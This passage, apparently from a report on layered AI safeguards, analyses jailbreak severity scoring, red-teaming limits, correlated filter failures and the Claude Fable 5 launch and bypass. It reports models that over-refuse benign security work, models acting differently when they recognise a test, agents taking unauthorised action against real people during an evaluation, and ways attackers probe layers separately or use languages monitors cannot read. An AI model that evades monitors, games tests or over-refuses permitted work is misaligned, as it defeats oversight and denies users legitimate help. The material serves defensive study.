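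The two scores together class a finding as P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). A working security scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named someone else's system as a target. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user asked for.

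This last rule makes scoring more consistent, but it doesn't solve the identity problem described earlier, because a model in everyday use still cannot check such a claim.

The method also treats excessive refusal as a failure. Oathout and colleagues write requests on the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk increases. Without this check, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about computer security, even though most people who ask such questions are developers, students and defenders.

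In September 2026, Scale AI ran 1,849 prompts written by people against six models. A language model marked an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate, 44%, came from an open-weight model. All the closed frontier models stayed under 16%, and the two best under 1%. The prompts were single messages written in advance, so nobody adapted them to a particular model or followed up after a refusal. A rate below 1% means a model resists first attempts, which is much easier than resisting an expert for six hours. Scale AI sells red-teaming, so it has an interest in showing that models need it.

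The classes P0 to P2 apply to a single conversation. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreak techniques, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, which it published when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 after a bypass report in June 2026. It is meant to give companies and governments a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The scale has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that helps only novices.
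- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter has kept secret gets 0.

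The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If that factor were three, a CJS-4 finding would be 27 times as serious as a CJS-1 finding. A finding with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others, but they can't lower it. This protects against a company downgrading an embarrassing finding after the calculation. The company could still influence the scores used in the calculation, since judging capability gain takes expertise and some discretion.

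A jailbreak's level also depends on when it is scored. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The capability gain would have been large if the model had found the flaw before any other tool could. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would score zero. Discoverability, by contrast, can rise overnight if someone publishes a secret technique. Developers would therefore have to date their scores and rescore open findings from time to time.

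### From findings to better defences

When red-teamers find an attack that works, the quickest response is to block that particular attack. The block may not last, as UK AISI's expectation about GPT-5.6 suggests, because an attacker can often change the wording and keep the idea. Training the filters on many variations of the attack is more durable. The training data also needs harmless requests that resemble the attack, or the filters may learn to react to its style, as the over-sensitive injection detectors described earlier did.

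Some red-teaming findings call for a different design. Such findings led to Anthropic's exchange classifier, described earlier, because the old output filter had no access to the request and extra training examples could not have changed that.

Developers have to keep some attacks out of a filter's training data so that they can test it. Suppose one red-teamer submits 500 variations of the same idea. If a developer randomly picks 400 of them for training and keeps the other 100 for the test, the filter will probably recognise those 100, and its score will be a poor measure of how well it handles new attacks. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in their tests of probes by using only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training a classifier.

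Such a test set still becomes less useful over time. Each time developers choose the filter version that scores best on it, they fit the filter a little more closely to those attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore advise regular red-teaming by people alongside automated tests. They suggest that automated red-teaming could supply better training data in future.

The developer then has to attack the changed system again. OpenAI made several updates in response to UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but without a test of the final version, outsiders could not tell how much harder the next jailbreak would be.

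### What red teams miss

Backdoors with a hidden trigger are very hard to find by attacking the model. For example, a trigger made of four words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, could be any of 10¹⁶ sequences. If each of the roughly 1.7 million queries in Anthropic's four tests had tried a different sequence, they would have covered less than one in five billion of the possibilities. The real odds may be better, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the backdoor. Even so, a scanner that looks for traces of the trigger inside the model has a much better chance of finding it than a red team.

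Less common languages are another gap. UK AISI warns that an attacker and a capable model may be able to communicate in a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model cannot interpret. A red team that works only in English would not notice this. The gap can widen when the main model is updated and the filter is not, because the new version may handle languages that the old guard model does not. Testing every language would take a lot of work, since repeating Anthropic's eight questions in 50 languages would mean 400 questions, each needing a rubric and graders who can read the answers.

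Tools also multiply the possibilities. Anthropic's protocol grades written answers to questions and doesn't cover what an agent might do with access to e-mail or a company's files. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having experts judge what it builds. An assistant with 10 tools can use three different ones in 720 possible sequences, so a red team can try only a selection. If the operator adds an eleventh tool after the test, sequences that include it will be untested.

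Testing agents with real tools can be dangerous. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Testers can reduce this risk by isolating the agents, but isolation makes the test less like real use.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its earlier tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none in which a model reasoned openly about doing so, but in a few cases a model recognised the test and acted differently. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, red-teaming will make its safety training look stronger than it is. A separate filter doesn't have this problem unless it uses a model that also behaves differently when it suspects a test.

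Finally, every result applies to one version of the system. A new model, a different threshold or a fault in the software that connects the components can invalidate it. The weakness that SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, is an example. No developer can repeat 1,736 hours of human red-teaming after every update. Developers can rerun stored attacks each time, but this only checks for weaknesses that somebody has already found.

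## What happens when the layers are combined

The usual argument for several layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose an input filter, the model's safety training and an output filter each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. The share that passes all three is then

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

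or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that everyone recommends layers but nobody works out what a layer is worth, and that the multiplication needs correcting wherever independence fails.

### The effect of a shared weakness

The correction can be large. Suppose 5% of attacks defeat all three layers for the same reason, perhaps because they use a language that none of the layers handles well. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other attacks. The share that gets through is now

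0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.050

or 5%, fifty times as much as before. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each would catch 90% of attacks in both cases. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly help either. With independent failures it would cut the share from 0.1% to 0.01%, but here the share would stay at about 5%.

Most overlaps are less clear-cut than this. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two layers that check the same input:

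P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and ρ is 0, 1% of attacks get past both. If ρ is 0.4, 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, get past both. If ρ is 1, the layers always miss the same attacks, so the second adds nothing. A correlation between 0 and 1 reduces the benefit of layering but doesn't remove it, because the second layer still catches some attacks that the first misses.

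### How often real layers fail together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. The problem may be worse with language models. The paper cites research on many pairs of models whose errors became more correlated as the models became more capable.

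The most direct measurement for agents comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks that approve or block an agent's action before it runs. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
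|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges' misses had a correlation of about 0.43. To make such results easier to compare, Yang converts them into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. The rules and one judge came to about 2. Even four judges together were worth fewer than two independent layers. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference, as a DeepSeek model paired with each of the others gave between 1.3 and 1.4.

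A layer's accuracy alone was a poor guide to what it added. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud computing, the share of dangerous actions they missed fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting actions referred to a human as missed). But the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that had got past three judges. The original rules had caught 17 to 28 such actions, depending on which three judges came before them, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13.

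A list of patterns is still not a strong defence. The rule layer missed 52.9% of a set of actions it was not written for, so it would let through about half of what a judge missed. On another team's test set, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The study also did not test attacks adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them all. Yang concludes only that the tests detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, which is weaker than showing that they are independent.

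Anthropic's January 2026 paper provides similar evidence for filters on answers. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on stored red-team conversations and found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with the larger text classifier also lowered the attack success rate substantially, while combining the two text classifiers lowered it only modestly. This is more striking because the researchers had trained the probe on another text classifier's verdicts, which could have passed on that classifier's mistakes. Reading activations seems to add evidence beyond the text alone. The researchers chose and tested each combination's weights on the same data, but a plain average of the probe and classifier scores did almost as well.

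Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against an automated attack that does adapt to them. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. Without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded. With the best of six safeguards, 65% succeeded, and with all six together, 57% did. When the attack was run against the six one at a time, it beat every one of them on 47% of requests, so separate tests would have suggested a 47% success rate for the combination. Combining the safeguards therefore gave less than half the improvement over the best single safeguard that a developer would have calculated from separate tests.

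The seventh safeguard, a guard model, provided most of the protection. It let through 3% of attacks by itself, compared with 2% for all seven safeguards together. But a different kind of automated attack got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the computing budget. A system that depends so heavily on one layer has little protection left when someone finds that layer's weakness.

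Filters can miss the same attacks because some harmful requests are easier than others to get a model to answer, not only because the filters share a flaw. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, success on each request had a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs. No pair of safeguards had a correlation that exceeded this by more than the measurement error. Yang estimates that difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on how one measures it. If difficulty is the cause, replacing one filter with another may achieve less than training the protected model to refuse the requests it answers most readily.

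These are early results from small or artificial tests. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a key unanswered question is whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough for defence in depth to give real assurance.

### False positives add up

More layers also mean more false positives. If three filters each flag 0.1% of harmless requests and any flag blocks a request, together they block up to 0.3%. The total is lower if some of the flagged requests overlap, and falls to 0.1% if all three filters flag exactly the same ones.

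An operator can reduce this by requiring filters to agree before blocking anything. The table applies three such rules to the example above, where each filter misses 10% of attacks.

| Rule for blocking | Attacks missed, independent failures | Attacks missed, 5% defeat all three | Harmless traffic blocked, independent false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any filter flags it | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
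| At least two flag it | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.0003% |
| All three flag it | 27.1% | 19.2% | One in a billion |

Waiting for a second flag before blocking lets through 28 times as many attacks as acting on the first if the filters fail independently, but only about a sixth more if they share the weakness. In the latter case, it still removes nearly all of the false positives. An operator therefore needs to know how often the filters miss the same attacks before choosing a rule.

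The last column is optimistic, because a harmless question about computer security may well set off all three filters. Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts, first one at a time and then together. Sixty prompts were refused with at least one of the safeguards running alone. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that had been answered in every single-safeguard test. Some safeguards changed the prompt or how the model produced its answer, which affected both the model and the other safeguards. The combined system answered only two of another 400 prompts, which were chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals.

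Few products would use such a clumsy combination, and the model refused 8 of the 100 prompts even without safeguards. Still, a developer who adds up the error rates of separate filters can underestimate both how many attacks get through and how many harmless requests are blocked.

### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if almost all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will flag 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of its flags will be correct.

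The general formula is

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where precision is the share of flags that are correct, π is the share of traffic that is harmful, t is the share of harmful traffic that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless traffic that it flags. When π is very small, precision depends mainly on f. Raising t from 95% to 100% in the example would add only five correct flags, while halving f would remove 2,500 false ones.

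If the filter only refuses requests, 5,000 people get an unnecessary refusal, which may be tolerable. If an investigator spends five minutes on each flag, the service needs about 425 hours of work a day to find 95 harmful exchanges. A second check can make this manageable. If it catches 95% of the harmful exchanges among the flags and clears 99% of the harmless ones, about 90 harmful and 50 harmless exchanges remain, so 64% of the remaining flags are correct. This again depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check reacts to the same harmless words as the first, it will clear far fewer harmless exchanges.

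Published tests tend to hide the problem of false alerts because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test data, then tested its own detectors at lower rates. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which looks respectable, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. The share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

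The number of people available to review flags often determines the threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore recommends setting the threshold from harmless traffic alone, at whatever false-positive rate the reviewers can handle. If the service above could review only 500 flags a day, it would have to cut false positives to about 0.005% of traffic and accept that more attacks would pass.

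### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if attempts are unlimited. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), but only a 2% chance in 20. Improving the filters enough to halve the success rate per attempt would only lower the 63% to 39%. Suspending an account after 20 failed attempts therefore reduces the risk more than a considerable improvement in any filter would, and it makes all of the filters more effective.

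The evidence on long campaigns fits this. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the first defence to fail lasted until round 39, while a limit of 20 attempts would have ended each campaign after round two. Leak scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so an operator who waited for small leaks to get worse would have had little warning. Counting failed attempts would have given a much earlier signal.

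How strict the limit has to be depends on the defences behind it. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked everything in the system prompt within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's worst leak, which contained all three secrets, took 300 rounds.

Usage limits can also stop attacks they were not designed to stop. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) found that limits meant to prevent excessive consumption also prevented some leaks of sensitive information, because they cut off sequences of requests before they were complete. An operator should not count on this protection, since a slower attacker might stay under the limit.

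Suspending an account doesn't help either if new accounts are free. Someone with 50 accounts and 20 tries on each is back to 1,000 tries and a 63% chance of success, unless the provider can link the accounts. Account limits also do little against prompt injection by e-mail, where the attacker doesn't need an account with the provider.

The simple calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. The resulting 63% is too high for a careless attacker who keeps repeating an attack that a filter reliably blocks, and too low for one who learns from each failure.

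### Choosing layers that fail differently

The measurements suggest that layers work better together when they use different evidence. A text classifier examines words, a probe examines activations, a permission rule checks a tool call's arguments, and account monitoring tracks behaviour over time. An attack that evades one of these is less likely to evade the others than if all four were text classifiers.

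Different training data should help too, because a detector can learn quirks of its training examples instead of signs of the attack. Abbasi and colleagues found that none of the detectors they trained on one collection of agent records did better than chance on another, although one of the same designs was almost perfect when trained and tested within that second collection. Two filters trained on the same narrow set of examples could share this weakness even if they came from different companies.

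Several improvements to the same component still count as one layer. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) compares a language model to a doughnut, whose hole stands for jailbreaks, prompt injections and random errors. Extra safety training and a stricter system prompt may make the hole smaller, but the language model is still a single slice in the Swiss cheese model. Adding layers requires separate components elsewhere in the application.

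Several layers are not enough if an attacker can work on each one separately. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study from FAR.AI and UK AISI, found that a pipeline that had stopped every ordinary attack on one test set let through 71% of attacks designed against its individual layers.

Providers should avoid showing which layer refused a request. A refusal that identifies the input filter, for example, helps an attacker work out what that filter blocks. Refusals reveal less if they all use the same wording and arrive after a similar delay. But this also gives harmless users a vaguer explanation, so they need a way to report mistaken refusals. Providers should still record which layer refused, because their staff need that information to find faults.

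Counting layers also makes sense only for a particular threat. A well-protected system should have both signing and filtering, but they address different attacks, so neither catches what the other misses. Suppose a system faces 100 jailbreak attempts and 100 altered model files in a year, and that filters miss 10% of the jailbreaks while signature checks miss 1% of the altered files. Ten jailbreaks and one altered file get through, which is 5.5% of all the attacks. Multiplying the two miss rates would wrongly give 0.1%.

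### How the layers improve one another

Layers can make each other more effective even when they don't back each other up. When monitoring finds accounts that have been getting harmful answers past the filters, investigators can pass the conversations to the red team. The red team works out which layer failed and tries variations to see what else gets through. Developers then use the results to retrain the filter, and sign the new version so that an intruder can't replace it with a weaker one undetected.

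A better filter also improves monitoring. If retraining halves a filter's false positives, an ordinary account will collect half as many flags, so the operator can investigate or suspend accounts after fewer flags. This works only if the operator records blocked requests as well as completed ones. An attacker's blocked requests are often the best evidence of what they are trying to do.

However, if developers train every filter on the same red-team findings, the filters will gradually come to detect the same attacks and miss the same new ones. Developers can limit this overlap by using some findings to train only one filter. Anthropic's experience with the probe suggests that layers that read different signals can stay fairly independent even when trained on the same data, so this precaution matters most for filters of the same type.

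### Limiting what an agent can do

Some security researchers think operators rely too much on recognising attacks. They would rather restrict an agent's permissions and the movement of data, so that a successful injection can do little harm. A permission rule checks only whether an action is allowed, so rewording the attack does not help the attacker.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives preliminary support for this. Attacks on an agent with a defence enforced outside the model succeeded 4.2% of the time at first and 2.6% after the attacker adapted. Other researchers had found that adaptive attacks on defences inside the model succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported rates near zero. The new result comes from only three runs, so the small fall from 4.2% to 2.6% means little. The gap between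 those rates and 90% is much harder to dismiss, even though the experiments differed.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, introduced in 2025, which builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. In the delivery example, a planning model would read only the employee's request and write a short program to find the supplier's latest offer, extract the delivery date, and send a confirmation to the address on record. A separate model with no access to tools would read the e-mails and supply the date. Ordinary software would run the program, keep track of which values came from the e-mails, and check the operator's rules before each tool call.

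An instruction planted in an e-mail would reach only the model without tools, so it couldn't add a step such as listing the company's files. It could still make that model report the wrong date. Preventing harm through the data itself requires further rules, such as a ban on sending private information to anyone not authorised to read it.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives tasks to others, using five models and 949 attack cases per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The benefit varied widely between models: the success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers warn against treating the GPT-5.5 result as general immunity, because the attacks came from a fixed benchmark.

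In every attack that still succeeded, one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any such system with at least one untrusted source has this vulnerability, even if every agent is secure by itself. Their extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it.

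On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Much of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before the data has been read. A request to carry out the tasks a colleague has listed in an e-mail doesn't fit that design, because the steps depend on what the e-mail contains.

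Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report losses of up to 30% for similar designs on another benchmark, but they consider the usual comparison unfair because in real products an unprotected agent often has to ask a person before it does anything important, and the benchmarks don't count those interruptions. With basic data-flow rules, an agent needs approval only for actions that the rules cannot clear. In their tests, this reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

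Their own agent can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. For an e-mail with ten tasks, the user would answer one question instead of ten, but approving the e-mail also approves any planted instruction the user failed to notice.

The guarantees also have conditions. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that the data labels and rules are correct. Garby (2026) adds in *The LLMbda Calculus* that such systems often relax their guarantee to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely.

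For agents that handle untrusted text, the evidence supports using permission limits as the main protection against serious damage, and detection to reduce the number of attacks that reach those limits. A loss of 13 points may be too much for a general assistant, but it should matter less for an agent with a narrow job, like the one that confirms deliveries, because the operator can specify in advance nearly everything it needs to do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) likewise presents the design as an addition to filters and sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs). A rule that tracks where data came from can stop an agent from sending stolen data in a plausible e-mail, which a sandbox that permits e-mail would let through.

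Permission limits are much less useful against jailbreaks, because a user who wants instructions for a weapon needs only a written answer, which an agent with no tools can provide.

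## The layered safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in practice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with most of the defences described so far. It took the model offline three days later, after the US government learned of a way around one of them. The company, outside testers and critics have all written about the case, so we can trace what several of the layers did.

### One model, two products

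Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. An earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers access to it through its Project Glasswing programme. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Fable 5 as a model of the same class that is safe enough for everyone. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

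The safeguards had to restrict a strong ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. In its June system card, Anthropic reports a test in which models had to write them for a version of Firefox with some of its protections removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, previously the company's most capable generally available model.

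Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, and the development of frontier AI. The cybersecurity filter is a cascade of a probe and a language-model classifier, like Anthropic's weapons filters. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Software that calls the model directly gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

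Someone who triggers the cyber filter still gets help from the fallback, but only about as much as Opus 4.8 already offered. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5 adds nothing to the cyber abilities available to the public. That conclusion holds only while the classifiers work, and it assumes that Opus 4.8 is a safe substitute, which was not always true in the prompt-injection tests described earlier.

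Safety training, access controls and offline monitoring supplement the classifiers. To support the monitoring, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on models of this class be stored for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says that it will not train models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it. The rule removes the gap in monitoring that zero data retention creates, but customers have to give up some privacy to use the model.

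### Four categories of cyber use

Much security work is dual use, meaning that it can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic therefore trained the cyber classifiers to distinguish four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
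| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false positives |

The second category contains the daily work of many security professionals, but a classifier cannot check who has permission to do it.

The large fraction of blocked requests in the third category is intentional. The classifiers block requests that are probably harmless, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company made it much larger than in any earlier launch.

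A margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and those above 0.7 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.6, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 0.2 lets through requests that would otherwise have scored up to 0.8, including some harmful ones. With the threshold at 0.4, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would otherwise have scored up to 0.6, all of them harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks every ordinary request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

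Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak, which might lower a score from 0.95 to almost zero.

The safety margin means that some harmless requests also trigger the safeguards. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average can hide a problem concentrated among a few users. If 4% of sessions fall back, every user might see it happen occasionally, or one user in 25 might find the model useless for their job.

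Security researchers complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity veteran, said even a request to "write secure code" set them off. Anthropic classes secure coding as benign, so by its own definition this was a mistake rather than a borderline decision. The article also reports a complaint that the model rejected tasks as innocuous as reading a blog post.

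### Attacks before and after the launch

Anthropic's main published evidence for the cyber filters came from people and programs that tried to break them. The company expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be perfect.

An automated attacker, built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training against harmful requests, tried to get each target to complete a set of short hacking tasks. It could make up to 400 calls to the target and go back to an earlier point whenever a filter blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards, but 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual use.

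The launch announcement also cites more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, those hours came from a public competition in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar filters, not Fable 5. They made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. A private competition against Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful, which is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.15% per submission. Participants in both competitions had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not rewind a conversation after a block.

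Another partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But UK AISI's red team developed its own jailbreak, and within a few hours got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the attack sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task, though not reliably for a whole task. UK AISI warns that these were interim results from a short test and do not measure how strong the filters are compared with other filters.

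Long tasks give the filters more to examine. On a benchmark in which a model tries to build exploits over up to 300 turns, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. In most attempts, the model had therefore done some work before the block.

Independent testers found a similar difference between old and adaptive attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. The study's later version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, added Fable 5.1 and counted successes more strictly, requiring at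 least four of five judge models to agree.

In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, the bug-bounty company 0DIN reports running its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 0DIN expects that number to rise. The counts do not measure how much harm each jailbreak made possible.

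A public claim soon after the launch concerned a different layer, the model's safety training. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator reported getting Fable 5 to discuss sensitive subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that the hacker had talked the model out of its refusals but had not got past the separate classifiers. By that account, the safety training failed but the filters still protected the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic added that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said that a review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced really dangerous content, but only Anthropic's word supports this.

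### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with one hidden filter. Anthropic was concerned that the model might speed up frontier AI development at companies with weaker precautions. If a user asked for help with, for example, the systems that train frontier models, the filter would make Claude less effective without notifying them. The cyber and biology filters did notify users when triggered.

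Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card. Willison (2026) pointed it out the day after the release in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash from AI researchers, developers and policy experts had begun within hours. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's principles, and called the hidden one the damaging part of the safety story.

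Hiding a safeguard's decisions gives attackers less to learn from, but a harmless user who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer cannot report the mistake or switch to another model. They might even conclude that a good research idea had failed. The developer also receives fewer user complaints, which are one of the main ways to discover false positives.

On 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic revised the system card. The safeguard now triggered a fallback to an Opus model, as the other safeguards did. Readers of the documentation had found the problem, which no technical layer had detected.

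### Amazon's report and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its cyber safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report and on 12 June imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, this included Anthropic staff who were not US citizens. The company's access controls could distinguish vetted Glasswing partners from ordinary customers, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

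The classifiers missed the requests in the report. Public accounts credit the discovery to external red-teaming by Amazon's researchers, not to Anthropic's offline monitoring, although the monitoring may have detected something that Anthropic has not disclosed. Anthropic closed the gap by retraining a filter.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It does not report how many cases it tested, or how well the classifier handles variations on the technique. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic does not say how much more often.

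Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards. The government approved it on 26 June for a set of US organisations, whose identities Anthropic could check. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

### The dispute over the bypass

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. It says that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company also says that the technique stayed within the safety margin because it allowed only routine defensive work of a kind that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution.

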